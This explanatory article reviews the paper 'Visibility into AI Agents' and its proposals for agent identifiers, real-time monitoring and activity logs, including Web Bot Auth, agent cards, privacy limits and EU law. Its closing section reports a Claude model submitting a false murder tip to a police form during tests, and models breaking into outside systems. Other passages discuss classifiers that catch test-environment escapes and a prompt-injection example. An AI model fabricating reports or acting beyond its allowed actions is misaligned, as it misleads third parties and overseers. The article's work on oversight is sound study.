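# "Visibility into AI Agents" (Chan et al., 2024): identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

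## The paper and its argument that the public will lack information about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world over many steps with little human supervision. A traveller might ask one to plan and pay for a trip, and a company might have one screen job applications. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, is a research paper on what people can find out about such systems once they are in use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led the team of twelve authors from several institutions. They posted the paper in January 2024 and presented it that June in Rio de Janeiro at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

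"Visibility into AI Agents" defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It predicts that governments and the public will have little of this information by default, and it assesses three ways of getting more. Agent identifiers mark an agent's outputs so that others can tell an agent is involved, real-time monitoring checks its activity as it happens, and activity logs keep a record for later. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Some of the options it presents are far more intrusive than others, and it does not urge anyone to adopt them immediately. It calls for more research first, including on the harm the measures could do.

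### What makes a system an agent

Agency here is a matter of degree. The authors measure it on four axes, which come from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), an earlier paper that Chan also led:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out the steps.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
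- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its builders had designed or trained it to achieve one particular, quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

A website that lists flights by price scores low on all four. An assistant scores much higher if it is told only "get me to Lisbon on Friday, cheaply" and then picks the flight, pays for it, and rebooks when the airline cancels. It would still count as an agent if the traveller had to approve the payment.

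Directness of impact probably has the most influence on the kind of harm to expect from an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic AI systems, contrasts agents that can break into a website directly with chatbots, which often do harm through a person who acts on their output. For instance, the person might run malicious code that the chatbot wrote.

Most current agents are built around a language model. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, gives the model a memory, helps it plan and connects it to tools such as a browser or a payment system. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, and someone can turn the chatbot into an agent long after the model's release.

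### Who sees what when an agent books a flight

The paper describes five parties. The user sets the goal. The developer builds the system or part of it, such as the scaffolding. The deployer runs the agent, or its underlying model, and serves it to users. The compute provider supplies the hardware, and service providers maintain the websites, tools and interfaces that the agent uses. One company can hold several of these roles, and in 2024 the deployers of the most capable models were also their developers.

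Suppose the traveller asks for a return flight to Lisbon under a price limit and lets the agent use a stored card. The instruction goes to the deployer's servers, where the scaffolding passes it to the model. The model writes a plan and sends a search request to an airline's website. The website returns fares, which become new input to the model. The model compares them with a second airline's fares, chooses a flight, and sends the passenger's name and card details to the booking page, which triggers a payment request to the bank. After receiving confirmation, the agent reports that the trip is booked.

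The traveller sees only the instruction, the report and any request for approval along the way. The airline sees the requests that reach its own site and the replies it sends. It doesn't see the traveller's instruction or the rival's fare, and it may not know that software made the requests unless something marks them. The bank sees only a payment. The compute provider can measure how much hardware the work uses, and might infer more if it tried. A developer that only supplied the model to someone else sees nothing of this trip.

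The deployer sees the whole exchange, because every input and output passes through its systems. Chan and colleagues begin with deployers mainly for this reason, since a deployer could attach an identifier, check an action or keep a record as the data pass through. They add that the most capable models of the time were available only through deployers, and that using a deployer is often easier than running a system oneself. This arrangement does not cover agents that people run without a deployer, which need separate treatment.

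However, Chan notes in a blog post summarising the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that deployers may not use their access, for example out of concern for privacy. The chain above also carries no information to a regulator or the public, so a deployer could have a complete view of a million bookings while everyone else had only anecdotes.

### Five risks, and what one would need to know

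"Visibility into AI Agents" names five kinds of risk from agents. These risks require rather different information, which helps explain why the paper proposes several measures instead of one.

The first risk "Visibility into AI Agents" discusses is malicious use. An agent multiplies what one person can do and depends less on that person's skill than a simpler tool would. If agents run a financial scam, the victims and the regulator need to know which agent made a given transaction and which user is behind it, and a count of existing agents would be of little help.

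A count does help with overreliance. People may hand important work to agents that then malfunction because of a design flaw or an attack, and users without the relevant expertise may not notice. According to *The AI Agent Index*, users are also likely to trust the systems more as tasks grow longer, and may come to depend on them. Chan gives the example of a financial system that relies so heavily on the speed and expertise of agents that no human alternative remains. The agents then become too important to switch off, much as governments consider certain banks too big to fail. To foresee such dependence, a government would need figures on how far agents already operate in high-stakes sectors.

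Delayed and diffuse effects are harder to catch. The paper's example is an agent that does a company's hiring. If the agent has a slight bias against some group of applicants, each rejection looks defensible on its own, and a rejected applicant has nothing to compare it with. The pattern shows only across many decisions, perhaps over years, so an investigator needs records that cover the whole period. These may have to outlast the agent, because the company could shut it down and start another with the same instructions and memory, in which case the records of both belong together.

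Other harms can arise from interactions among many agents, even if none of them is faulty. Pricing agents that raise their prices in step may be colluding, even though a price rise by any one of them would be ordinary. Thousands of agents that move money quickly at the same time could crash a market, and something like this has already happened with high-frequency trading programs. The useful information in these cases is which agents dealt with each other and how their behaviour was correlated. A single deployer has only part of this information if the other agents belong to its competitors.

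Finally, an agent may start other agents to do parts of its task. Each sub-agent can also malfunction, come under attack or drift from what the user wanted. Stopping the original agent may leave the sub-agents running, so anyone trying to contain the damage needs to know which agent created which and what each can access.

In early 2024 much of this was a forecast. Chan described the agents of the day as rudimentary, able to create calendar events and do basic web searches but poor at planning or chaining tasks together. In November 2026 Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither of those two leading models, nor four others, met the research group Epoch AI's employee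 standard on its own work tasks. Agents now largely have the capability that the five risks presuppose. How many companies let them hire people or set prices is a separate question, of the kind the paper predicts outsiders will struggle to answer.

### The argument from delegation

Chan and colleagues base their case for visibility on a comparison with human delegation. People who delegate work no longer see it directly, and societies have built institutions that let them see some of it. Employers supervise their staff, shareholders rely on audits and reports to follow how managers run the firm, and citizens use freedom-of-information laws to learn what officials do on their behalf. If AI agents take over work from employees, managers and officials, the people who depend on that work will need something equivalent.

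Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of the twelve authors, has since worked out the theory behind this comparison in *Governing AI Agents*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review* (Kolt, 2026). He starts from what economists call information asymmetry, in which the agent knows things that the principal, the person it acts for, does not. Before hiring, a job candidate knows their own weaknesses better than the employer does, and afterwards the employer cannot easily tell how well the employee did the job. Similarly, users of AI agents may not know in advance whether a general assistant can handle a specialised business task, or afterwards whether it got its result by acceptable means.

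The common law closes part of the information gap for human agents by imposing a duty to disclose, which requires them to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal the material facts that they know or should know. Kolt doubts that this duty applies neatly to AI agents, because what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports that accurately, are open scientific questions. That seems a good reason to want records that do not depend on what the agent reports about itself.

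Employers monitor their own employees, and shareholders their own managers, so the comparison supports a user's claim to know what the user's agent is doing. It does not obviously support a government's claim to know what everybody's agents are doing. Financial regulation is a better parallel for that claim, because regulators already monitor human traders on behalf of people who never hired them. Chan et al. suggest that agents involved in trading might face requirements at least as strict. The justification is harm to third parties. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online business to its owner's full satisfaction while discriminating unfairly on price or buying goods that damage the environment. A public claim based on possible harm should be weak where little harm is possible, and Chan et al. accept this. Since knowing what someone's agent does can amount to knowing what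 that person does, they want the amount of information to rise with the risk of the activity.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Chan et al. consider developers' tests before release useful, but no substitute for watching agents in use. Developers are unlikely to find and fix every safety problem in advance, and users keep changing the system by adding tools. A company that tested the flight-booking agent would learn little about what happens when someone connects the same model to the payroll. Several of the five risks also arise only under conditions that are hard to recreate in a test, such as interaction with other firms' agents or years of use.

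"Visibility into AI Agents" argues that visibility is also needed into agents that a company uses only internally. The company is then both user and deployer, and possibly developer as well, so there may be no customer to complain and no outside service provider to notice anything odd. The agent can still affect people outside the company. For example, an in-house hiring agent can reject applicants who never chose to deal with it and may never learn that it exists.

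Visibility in this sense concerns how agents are used, which distinguishes it from the older ideas of explainability and transparency. Explainability concerns why a model produced a given output. Transparency, in the usual AI policy sense, concerns what a developer discloses about the system itself, such as its training data, design and test results. A regulator could know how many agents traded in a market on a certain day, and for whom, without understanding how the models work, and full access to one of those models would not supply that number. The ideas overlap in places, since an agent identifier could also carry test results.

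### Reception and Kolt's doubts

The Hebrew University's web page on the paper gives an undated count of 38 citations in the Scopus database. Kolt's article is the most developed treatment of the idea in law, but Kolt also co-wrote "Visibility into AI Agents", so the article is hardly independent support. It proposes three principles for governing agents: visibility, liability, and inclusivity, which means that agents should heed interests beyond their user's. Liability depends on visibility because a court must establish what caused the harm before it can hold someone responsible.

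Kolt thinks AI agents are in some respects easier to watch than people. They can produce detailed records automatically, and developers can read the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before making a decision. Researchers can also run experiments on agents that they could not run on people. For example, one team built deceptive agents to test whether safety techniques would work on them.

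Even so, Kolt concludes that visibility "remains limited". Agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary supervision, and a written chain of reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. The models are also black boxes, for technical and institutional reasons. Attempts to reverse-engineer them have focused mainly on "toy" versions much smaller than commercial ones. People outside the leading companies also know little about how those companies design and test their systems, and cannot examine the training data. The technical point may be out of date, since the studies Kolt cites for it appeared at conferences in 2022 and 2023. Scientific progress would not solve the institutional problem, which depends on what companies choose, or are legally required, to disclose.

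Kolt's remedy combines the three measures from the 2024 paper with wider access for outside auditors, including access to code and training data. Both can be introduced before researchers understand the models. Kolt warns that even effective monitoring only identifies problems, and someone still has to prevent or punish them.

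## Agent identifiers: showing that an agent is involved, and whose it is

If the booking request in the flight example carried an agent identifier, the airline would know that software had sent it, and possibly whose software it was. Chan et al. expect that identifiers could also help people find out that they had been talking to a machine, help governments count how often agents operate in high-stakes settings, and help investigators connect a harmful action to the user, developer and deployer behind it.

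### What to mark, and who gets to see it

An identifier's designer has to decide which outputs will carry it. Marking every output is probably unnecessary. The flight-booking agent might send dozens of search requests before it buys anything, and the bank mostly cares about the purchase. Chan et al. suggest marking outputs that matter because of the task, such as purchases, or because they pass some threshold, such as a request for a large amount of computing power.

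The designer must also decide who can see the identifier. In a payment, this could be the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination. An identifier would help some of these parties meet their legal duties. Online shops, for example, must already authenticate customers and protect their card details. Tracing harm that arises between agents may require other agents to see the identifier too.

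The remaining decision is whether an identifier should point to one particular agent or show only that some agent took part. The second kind is enough for telling people that they are dealing with a machine and for gathering statistics, but not for finding out whose agent emptied an account. Unique identifiers need stronger technical backing, probably cryptographic methods like those that let a computer prove which software it is running.

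Identifiers resemble watermarks, which are patterns that software hides in AI-generated images, audio or text to show their origin. But identifiers can also cover actions, such as a payment or a hotel cancellation, where there is no media to hold a watermark. Watermarks also do not usually show which system produced the content, and hostile users may be able to remove them easily.

The simplest identifier for a web request is a header, a line of text sent with the request. Browsers already send one called User-Agent, which gives the browser's name. A developer can easily add such a line, but so can an impostor, and the recipient can't tell the two apart from the text alone. Even an honest developer may have a reason not to identify an agent clearly. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent using the Chromium browser may present itself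 as Chromium so that pages display properly.

### The agent card and the scam example

An identifier is more useful if it leads to further information, which "Visibility into AI Agents" calls an agent card. An appendix gives a three-part list of what the card could contain.

One part describes the underlying system. It could include earlier incidents, whether the model is a modified version of another, and the results of tests of how agentic and general the system is and whether it has dangerous capabilities. A service provider could use this information to turn away agents that don't meet its security standards.

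Another part of the card describes the particular agent. It could record whether a user or another agent created it, which tools it can access, whether it has administrator rights on a computer, whether it has a fixed lifetime, how many people it can affect and how easily a human can oversee it. The card could also give the agent's goal, both as the user stated it and as the system appears to pursue it. The apparent goal is harder to record because somebody has to interpret the agent's behaviour, and the two goals may differ exactly when the agent is malfunctioning.

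The last part names the people and companies involved: the user, the compute provider, the tool providers and the developers, including those who built the scaffolding. It could even list any humans the agent has interacted with, but this seems hard to justify for ordinary tasks, because those people may never have agreed to deal with an agent.

Chan et al. use a financial scam to show how the card could help. Third parties complain to a regulator about an agent that is defrauding people. The agent's transactions carry an identifier, so the regulator looks up the matching card, finds the deployer, and asks it to investigate further or shut the agent down. The regulator can do this without understanding the model or searching through every deployer's customers.

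However, the example works only under three conditions. The identifier must be specific, because a label showing only that "an agent" made the payment would give the regulator no card to look up. The bank or the victim must be able to see the identifier. The deployer must attach it, since a scammer won't do so voluntarily. The procedure looks quite practical with a cooperative deployer, but it offers much less against a scammer who runs the agent without one.

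### A number for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) develops the specific kind of identifier in more detail, proposing an ID for each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one user's chat session. These IDs would work like aircraft tail numbers, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and lead to its maintenance history. Sessions need separate IDs because they can behave differently while running on the same model, for example if an attacker has hijacked only one of them.

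The proposed identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. Each new chat gets its own instance code and keeps it if the user reopens the chat later, because earlier incidents may still be relevant. If the user asks for a different answer and carries on from there, the new branch gets its own code and a link to the original. Deployers can't catch every case. A user who pastes an old conversation into a new chat breaks the link between them, and a user who combines two sessions in their own software creates a third system that the deployer never notices.

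Such an ID also has to resist forgery. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID in transit, invent an ID and attribute it to a reputable deployer, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Existing cryptographic tools could help against all three attacks, but they do not ensure that the information attached to an ID is correct. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document describing the model's safety tests, so an ID that linked to that document would have been authentic but out of date.

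*IDs for AI Systems* also describes a scam that is harder to trace. A user's agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several deployers, and each sub-agent makes fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company requires an ID before it connects a call and stores the ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses. They say that "conservatively" the IDs would only save time, but that matters when a scam is still running.

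Users gain little from identifying their own agents, so others would have to push for adoption. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Service providers could slow down agents without IDs, or let agents with IDs skip the puzzles that keep bots out of websites. Chan and colleagues cite the precedent of HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became the norm without central enforcement, largely because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and want agents without IDs to keep their access to services.

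### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

The nearest thing to a working agent identifier on the open web is Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. It replaces the forgeable line of text with a digital signature. If the flight-booking agent used it, a request to the airline would go as follows:

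1. In advance, the company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the airline, its software assembles a short text. This contains the name of the airline's site, the address of the published key, a fingerprint of that key, the time of signing and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
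3. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the signature along with the request, in headers that also give the address of the public key.
4. The airline's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired.
5. If the check succeeds, the airline can treat the address as the sender's identity and decide whether to allow, limit or block its requests.

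An impostor can copy the address but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. But if the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Developers can prevent some of this reuse by making the signature also cover the specific page and action. If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the public key from its website, but other sites may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies of the public key.

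The protocol identifies a service but not each user's session. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to a particular human, because others could use them to track that person. The airline would therefore learn which company's agent had sent the request, but would have to ask the company which traveller was behind it. The regulator in the scam example could likewise find the right deployer, but the deployer would need its own records to find the scammer.

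Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. The draft by Meunier, of the internet company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, became a working group document on 1 September 2026, and the IETF could still change or abandon it. Progress seems slower than planned, since the group's specifications were due for review by 30 April, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog.

The draft lists available tools for signing requests in several programming languages and for checking signatures on common web servers. Akamai, which like Cloudflare delivers and protects other companies' websites, presents the scheme as a way to validate bots without fixed lists of approved senders or private agreements. It is less clear how many agents sign their requests. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports that 80% of AI agents rely on User-Agent text and use no stronger method. DataDome has a commercial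 interest in the problem, but an academic survey, discussed below, has broadly similar findings.

### Agent cards in practice

Several designers have also created something they call a card. Google introduced the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. Its Agent Card is a machine-readable file that gives an agent's name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Other agents read the card to find out whether the agent can do a job and how to contact it.

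The card in "Visibility into AI Agents" is meant to help outsiders judge an agent and hold someone responsible for it, so it includes test results, past incidents, permissions and the user's identity. An A2A card is closer to an entry in a business directory. Both describe the provider and what the agent can do, but their similar names are not evidence that one design came from the other.

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion proposal to Web Bot Auth, describes a card that would state an agent's identity, its purpose, how many requests to expect from it, and its keys. This would help a website manage its visitors, but it would not give a regulator the system's history or the instructions that a particular user gave it.

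### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this idea a legal duty. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. There are some exceptions to these duties, for example for certain systems authorised by law to detect crime. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties apply from 2 August 2026.

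The duty to inform protects people, so it is of little use to the airline's server. If the agent books through a website and no employee reads the request, there may be nobody to inform except the traveller, who already knows. The duty applies much more clearly when an agent telephones the airline's staff. Even then, as *IDs for AI Systems* notes, people who know that they are dealing with an AI system may not know which one. Article 50 therefore covers the part of an agent identifier that tells people an AI system is involved, but not the part that tells them which one.

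### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far companies had got without such a duty. It follows an earlier index of the same name and covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The team screened 95 candidates for autonomy, impact and public availability, then recorded 45 fields of information about each agent it chose. It used only public information and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Two of the nine authors, Noam Kolt and Kevin Wei, also co-wrote "Visibility into AI Agents", so the choice of questions is not independent of that paper.

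| What the index looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 of 30 agents |
| Support for watermarks on generated media | 3 of 30 |
| Published, stable User-Agent text and internet addresses | 7 of 30 |
| Browser-like User-Agent text and home or local internet addresses, resembling human traffic | 6 of 30 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 of 30 (ChatGPT Agent) |
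| Support for A2A | 6 of 30, all business platforms |
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |

Staufer and colleagues summarise the first row as showing that most agents do not disclose their AI nature to users or third parties by default. The data support a slightly weaker claim, because the team read documentation and did not test how the agents behave. An agent might disclose that it is an AI even if its developer never documented this. Makers of business platforms also tend to leave disclosure to their customers, whose choices would not appear in the platform's documents.

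A website can check an agent against a published address list only if the developer publishes one, and 23 of the 30 had not published stable details of this kind. That is 77%, close to DataDome's 80%, though the two measures differ. Six developers had made their agents look like ordinary browsers. One company, Browser Use, advertised that its agent browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

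The team looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as protective measures, test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 56% of the entries. The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. For most of the others, the part of the agent card that describes tests would have to be left blank or filled with information from the model's developer. These figures were collected before Article 50 applied, so they don't measure compliance with it.

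### A valid signature on a bad request

A website operator who recognises an agent still doesn't know whether to trust it. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. Suppose an attacker hides instructions to buy gift cards on a web page that the flight-booking agent reads. If the agent followed them, it would sign the purchase as usual, and the signature would be valid. The 2025 index found documented weaknesses to this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, in two of five browser agents.

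One answer is to attach more than a name to the ID. *IDs for AI Systems* describes an auditor that checks a running agent's history for hidden instructions and, if it finds none, adds a certificate to the agent's ID. But the auditor would have to see the whole history, which may be as private as the traveller's email. A simpler answer is to use the ID only to link incidents to an agent and its deployer. If a malfunctioning agent disrupts several websites, each can report the same ID to the deployer, who then has good reason to investigate. A service provider acting alone could only block the agent from its own site.

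The objection defeats any plan to treat identified agents as safe, but it has much less force against using identifiers to find someone responsible afterwards. Even for that purpose, Chan and colleagues warn against relying on an ID alone as evidence, since a thief might have used it and the innocent owner may lack the expertise to prove this. Websites also should not infer much from a missing signature, because most web requests have none, including nearly all of those that people make themselves.

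### Exposing the person behind the agent

An identifier can expose an agent's user even if it contains no information about them. Websites could share records of where the same ID has appeared, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. If one agent handles someone's shopping, travel and medical appointments for a year, the pattern may be enough to work out who they are. Advertisers or political campaigns might then try to influence that person through the agent. The deployer's list of which ID belongs to which customer would also attract hackers, and a government could demand it.

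Some of the privacy risk is avoidable. "Visibility into AI Agents" recommends releasing details that identify a user only for a compelling reason or with an independent party's approval. A sensible arrangement would give an airline a number that doesn't reveal the traveller's identity. The deployer would keep the traveller's name, and the police could request it with a warrant. A large payment could justify stricter checks than a search for fares.

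How long the number should last is a harder trade-off. Using a new number for every task would make it difficult to follow a traveller from site to site, but it would also separate an agent from its past incidents, which are a large part of what Chan and colleagues want an ID to reveal. Links between old and new numbers that only the deployer can see would preserve some of that history, though outsiders would have to trust the deployer to report it.

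## Real-time monitoring and activity logs: what deployers can see and keep

An identifier can lead an investigator to the right deployer, but the deployer can't help much unless it monitored the agent's activity in real time or kept a record of it. Chan and colleagues treat these as separate measures and explain the difference with a messaging app. A filter can delete harmful messages as users send them, even if the company doesn't store any chats. A stored chat history doesn't stop harmful messages, but people can review it months later.

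In the flight example, real-time monitoring could be a program that inspects the payment request before it leaves the deployer's servers. An activity log would be the stored request, perhaps with the fares and instructions that led to it. Business customers may accept an automatic check but not a lasting copy of their confidential material on someone else's computers.

### What a live check can catch

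Agents are too fast and too numerous for people to watch every step, so Chan and colleagues expect software to do most of the monitoring. Because the software must flag actions as they happen, it is best at enforcing clear rules, such as a spending cap, a ban on certain tools, or, when an agent books a flight, a ban on sending card details to any site except the airline's. It can also flag unusual behaviour, though this presumably produces more false alarms.

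A monitor could also flag an influential agent even if it has broken no rule. The agent might make very large transactions, use a lot of computing power, run many sub-agents or connect to many physical systems at once. None of this is harmful in itself, but a malfunction in such an agent would do more damage.

The deployer can then block the action, inform the authorities, or pause the agent until the user confirms the request, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Pausing an agent by mistake can also leave its user worse off, for example if the cheap seat sells out in the meantime. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could ask for a human to review any decision that impedes their agent.

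The AI company Anthropic uses this kind of monitor in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

A biased hiring agent breaks no clear rule when it rejects one applicant, so a real-time monitor can't flag the bias until someone knows what pattern to look for. Finding that pattern requires past activity logs. Once researchers find a new kind of failure in the logs, they can write a rule for the monitor to catch it, so monitoring and logs work better together.

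### Why watching agents one at a time can fail

Checking each transfer separately can also miss a pattern across many agents. Suppose a deployer flags any transfer above $10,000, and within an hour 200 of its agents each send $9,000 to the same small group of accounts. None of the transfers is flagged, although together they come to $1.8 million. A rule that flags connected transfers totalling more than $1 million in an hour would catch them.

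Deciding which transfers are connected is difficult. The monitor could look for a common user, recipient or parent agent, and Chan and colleagues suggest using agent identifiers to track which agents have dealt with each other. Without some such link, the rule would also be triggered whenever enough customers paid their rent on the same morning. And if the 200 agents were split evenly across five deployers, each deployer would see only 40 agents and $360,000. A bank that received all the money could notice the pattern more easily.

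The paper suggests correlation between the agents' price movements as a signal of price collusion. This seems weaker evidence than a sum of money, because honest sellers also raise their prices together when their costs go up. Correlated prices would justify a closer look, but probably not an automatic block.

### What goes into a log

An activity log records some of an agent's inputs and outputs. It can also record changes to the agent, such as updates to its weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest that different people may want different logs. An investigator tracing a payment would probably start with the record of tool use, while a user trying to understand an odd choice might learn more from a record of how the agent managed its memory. Other logs could cover the agent's written reasoning or its criticism of its own work.

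Logs can also vary in detail. For the trip to Lisbon, a brief log might contain only the booking and its price. A full log would contain every fare the agent saw, every request it sent and the reasoning it wrote. The full log is far more useful if something goes wrong, but it costs more to store, takes more expertise to analyse and exposes more about the traveller. Deployers could also keep only samples, or only actions above some level of importance. Chan and colleagues think a regulator might demand complete records for agents in high-risk settings.

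Service providers such as airlines, banks and shops can also keep logs. These are more useful for finding out how agents affect the provider, while the deployer's logs are more useful for finding out how a tool affected the agent. Providers have their own reasons to study their logs, since they can use them to redesign interfaces that agents abuse. If an agent creates sub-agents, investigators may have to combine several logs to trace how a fault spread between them.

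Slow harms like the hiring agent's may call for logs that outlast the agent, but Chan and colleagues don't give a figure for how long to keep them. They also suggest recording how long an agent has run and whether it still writes to an outside memory, which could help a deployer decide whether to limit the agent's lifetime.

### The privacy objection

A log can reveal more about a user than an identifier can, because it may contain what the agent read and wrote on that person's behalf. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that governments or deployers could abuse logs for surveillance. European data protection law may also treat a log as personal data, for instance if the agent had access to files that identify people.

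Besides matching the amount of information to the risk, "Visibility into AI Agents" proposes limiting the granularity and quantity of what someone can access. Granularity is the amount of detail in the information, which can be aggregated into statistics, de-identified by removing names from individual records, or left fully identifiable. To limit quantity, a party might get every record, only those that match an approved search, or only particular records it has given a compelling reason to see.

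A statistics office that wants to know how many payments agents make each month needs only aggregate data. A safety researcher might get de-identified records of failed bookings through an approved search. The police could request one traveller's identifiable log, just as they could request the name behind an identifier. Some regulators may need identifiable records in larger numbers. The paper's example is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, which collects personal details of traders above a certain size to add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

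De-identification is probably the weakest of these protections, for the same reason that a nameless identifier can expose its user. Even statistics can leak something about an individual if the group is small. "Visibility into AI Agents" mentions differential privacy as a possible safeguard. It adds random noise to a statistic, so that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so anyone reading the result can learn very little about whether a particular person was in the data. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the statistic less accurate.

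### Aggregate analysis and no-retention contracts

Clio, a method that Anthropic presented in December 2024, comes close to the aggregated option. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can see what people use the system for, and how often, without reading their chats. In 2025 Anthropic began using Clio for its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with its models.

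This is good evidence that a deployer can answer some of the paper's questions, such as how much people rely on AI in a given occupation, with fairly little loss of privacy. But the minimum group size that protects users also hides rare events, so a single false report to the police among millions of sessions would not appear as its own group.

Aggregation also loses the order of events. In its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic had to analyse many business customers' agents one action at a time because it could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same session. That kind of analysis can count payments without showing what led an agent to make them.

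Some customers do not want the deployer to keep any data. Chan and colleagues report that in early 2024 some cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, subject to real-time checks for abuse. Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered "zero data retention" agreements to approved business customers, though Anthropic's allowed the company to keep the results of its safety checks.

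Limits on access matter only if records are kept. Under such an agreement, an investigator might learn that a check had flagged something, but would have to ask the customer what the agent had been doing. An honest company may well keep its own logs, which could be the better arrangement because its secrets stay on its own systems, but a fraudulent company would delete them. Chan and colleagues mention a possible compromise in which users or accountable representatives, such as a data trust, would decide who may use the data.

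### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

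The tip was marked as spam and never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. An ABC News story carried by 102.5 The Bone, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), quotes the police department calling the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other cases and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that nobody acted on, though the impact was minimal partly because of the spam filter. The case also fits the concern in "Visibility into AI Agents" about agents that a company uses only internally.

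An identifier would have shown that the tip came from software, and possibly that the software was Anthropic's. The police website could then have refused the tip, or somebody could have contacted the company in July. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had nobody to call back. However, an identifier in the spam folder might have gone unread for just as long.

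A real-time monitor could have stopped the tip from being sent, but only with the right rule. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. 102.5 The Bone quotes the company as explaining that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor built from the same list might have had the same gap. A rule requiring human approval for any form sent to the police would have been enough. A monitor that compared the tip with the rest of the session might also have detected that the model had seen no one.

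Anthropic's new monitoring tools blocked every case in the company's report, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the next mistake may look different. The company seems to share this concern, as it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools are reliable.

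Both Anthropic and the police already had logs. Anthropic found most of its cases by searching stored transcripts, and the police found the tip in their website's records once they knew what to look for. The logs let both organisations establish what had happened, but neither learned of the tip from its logs in July. Anthropic's review began that month with cybersecurity tests and only later extended to less severe behaviour. A routine search of every form its models submitted would probably have found the tip much sooner.

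Searching at this scale is difficult, even for a company with full access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related search for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found no other incident as serious as the first four.

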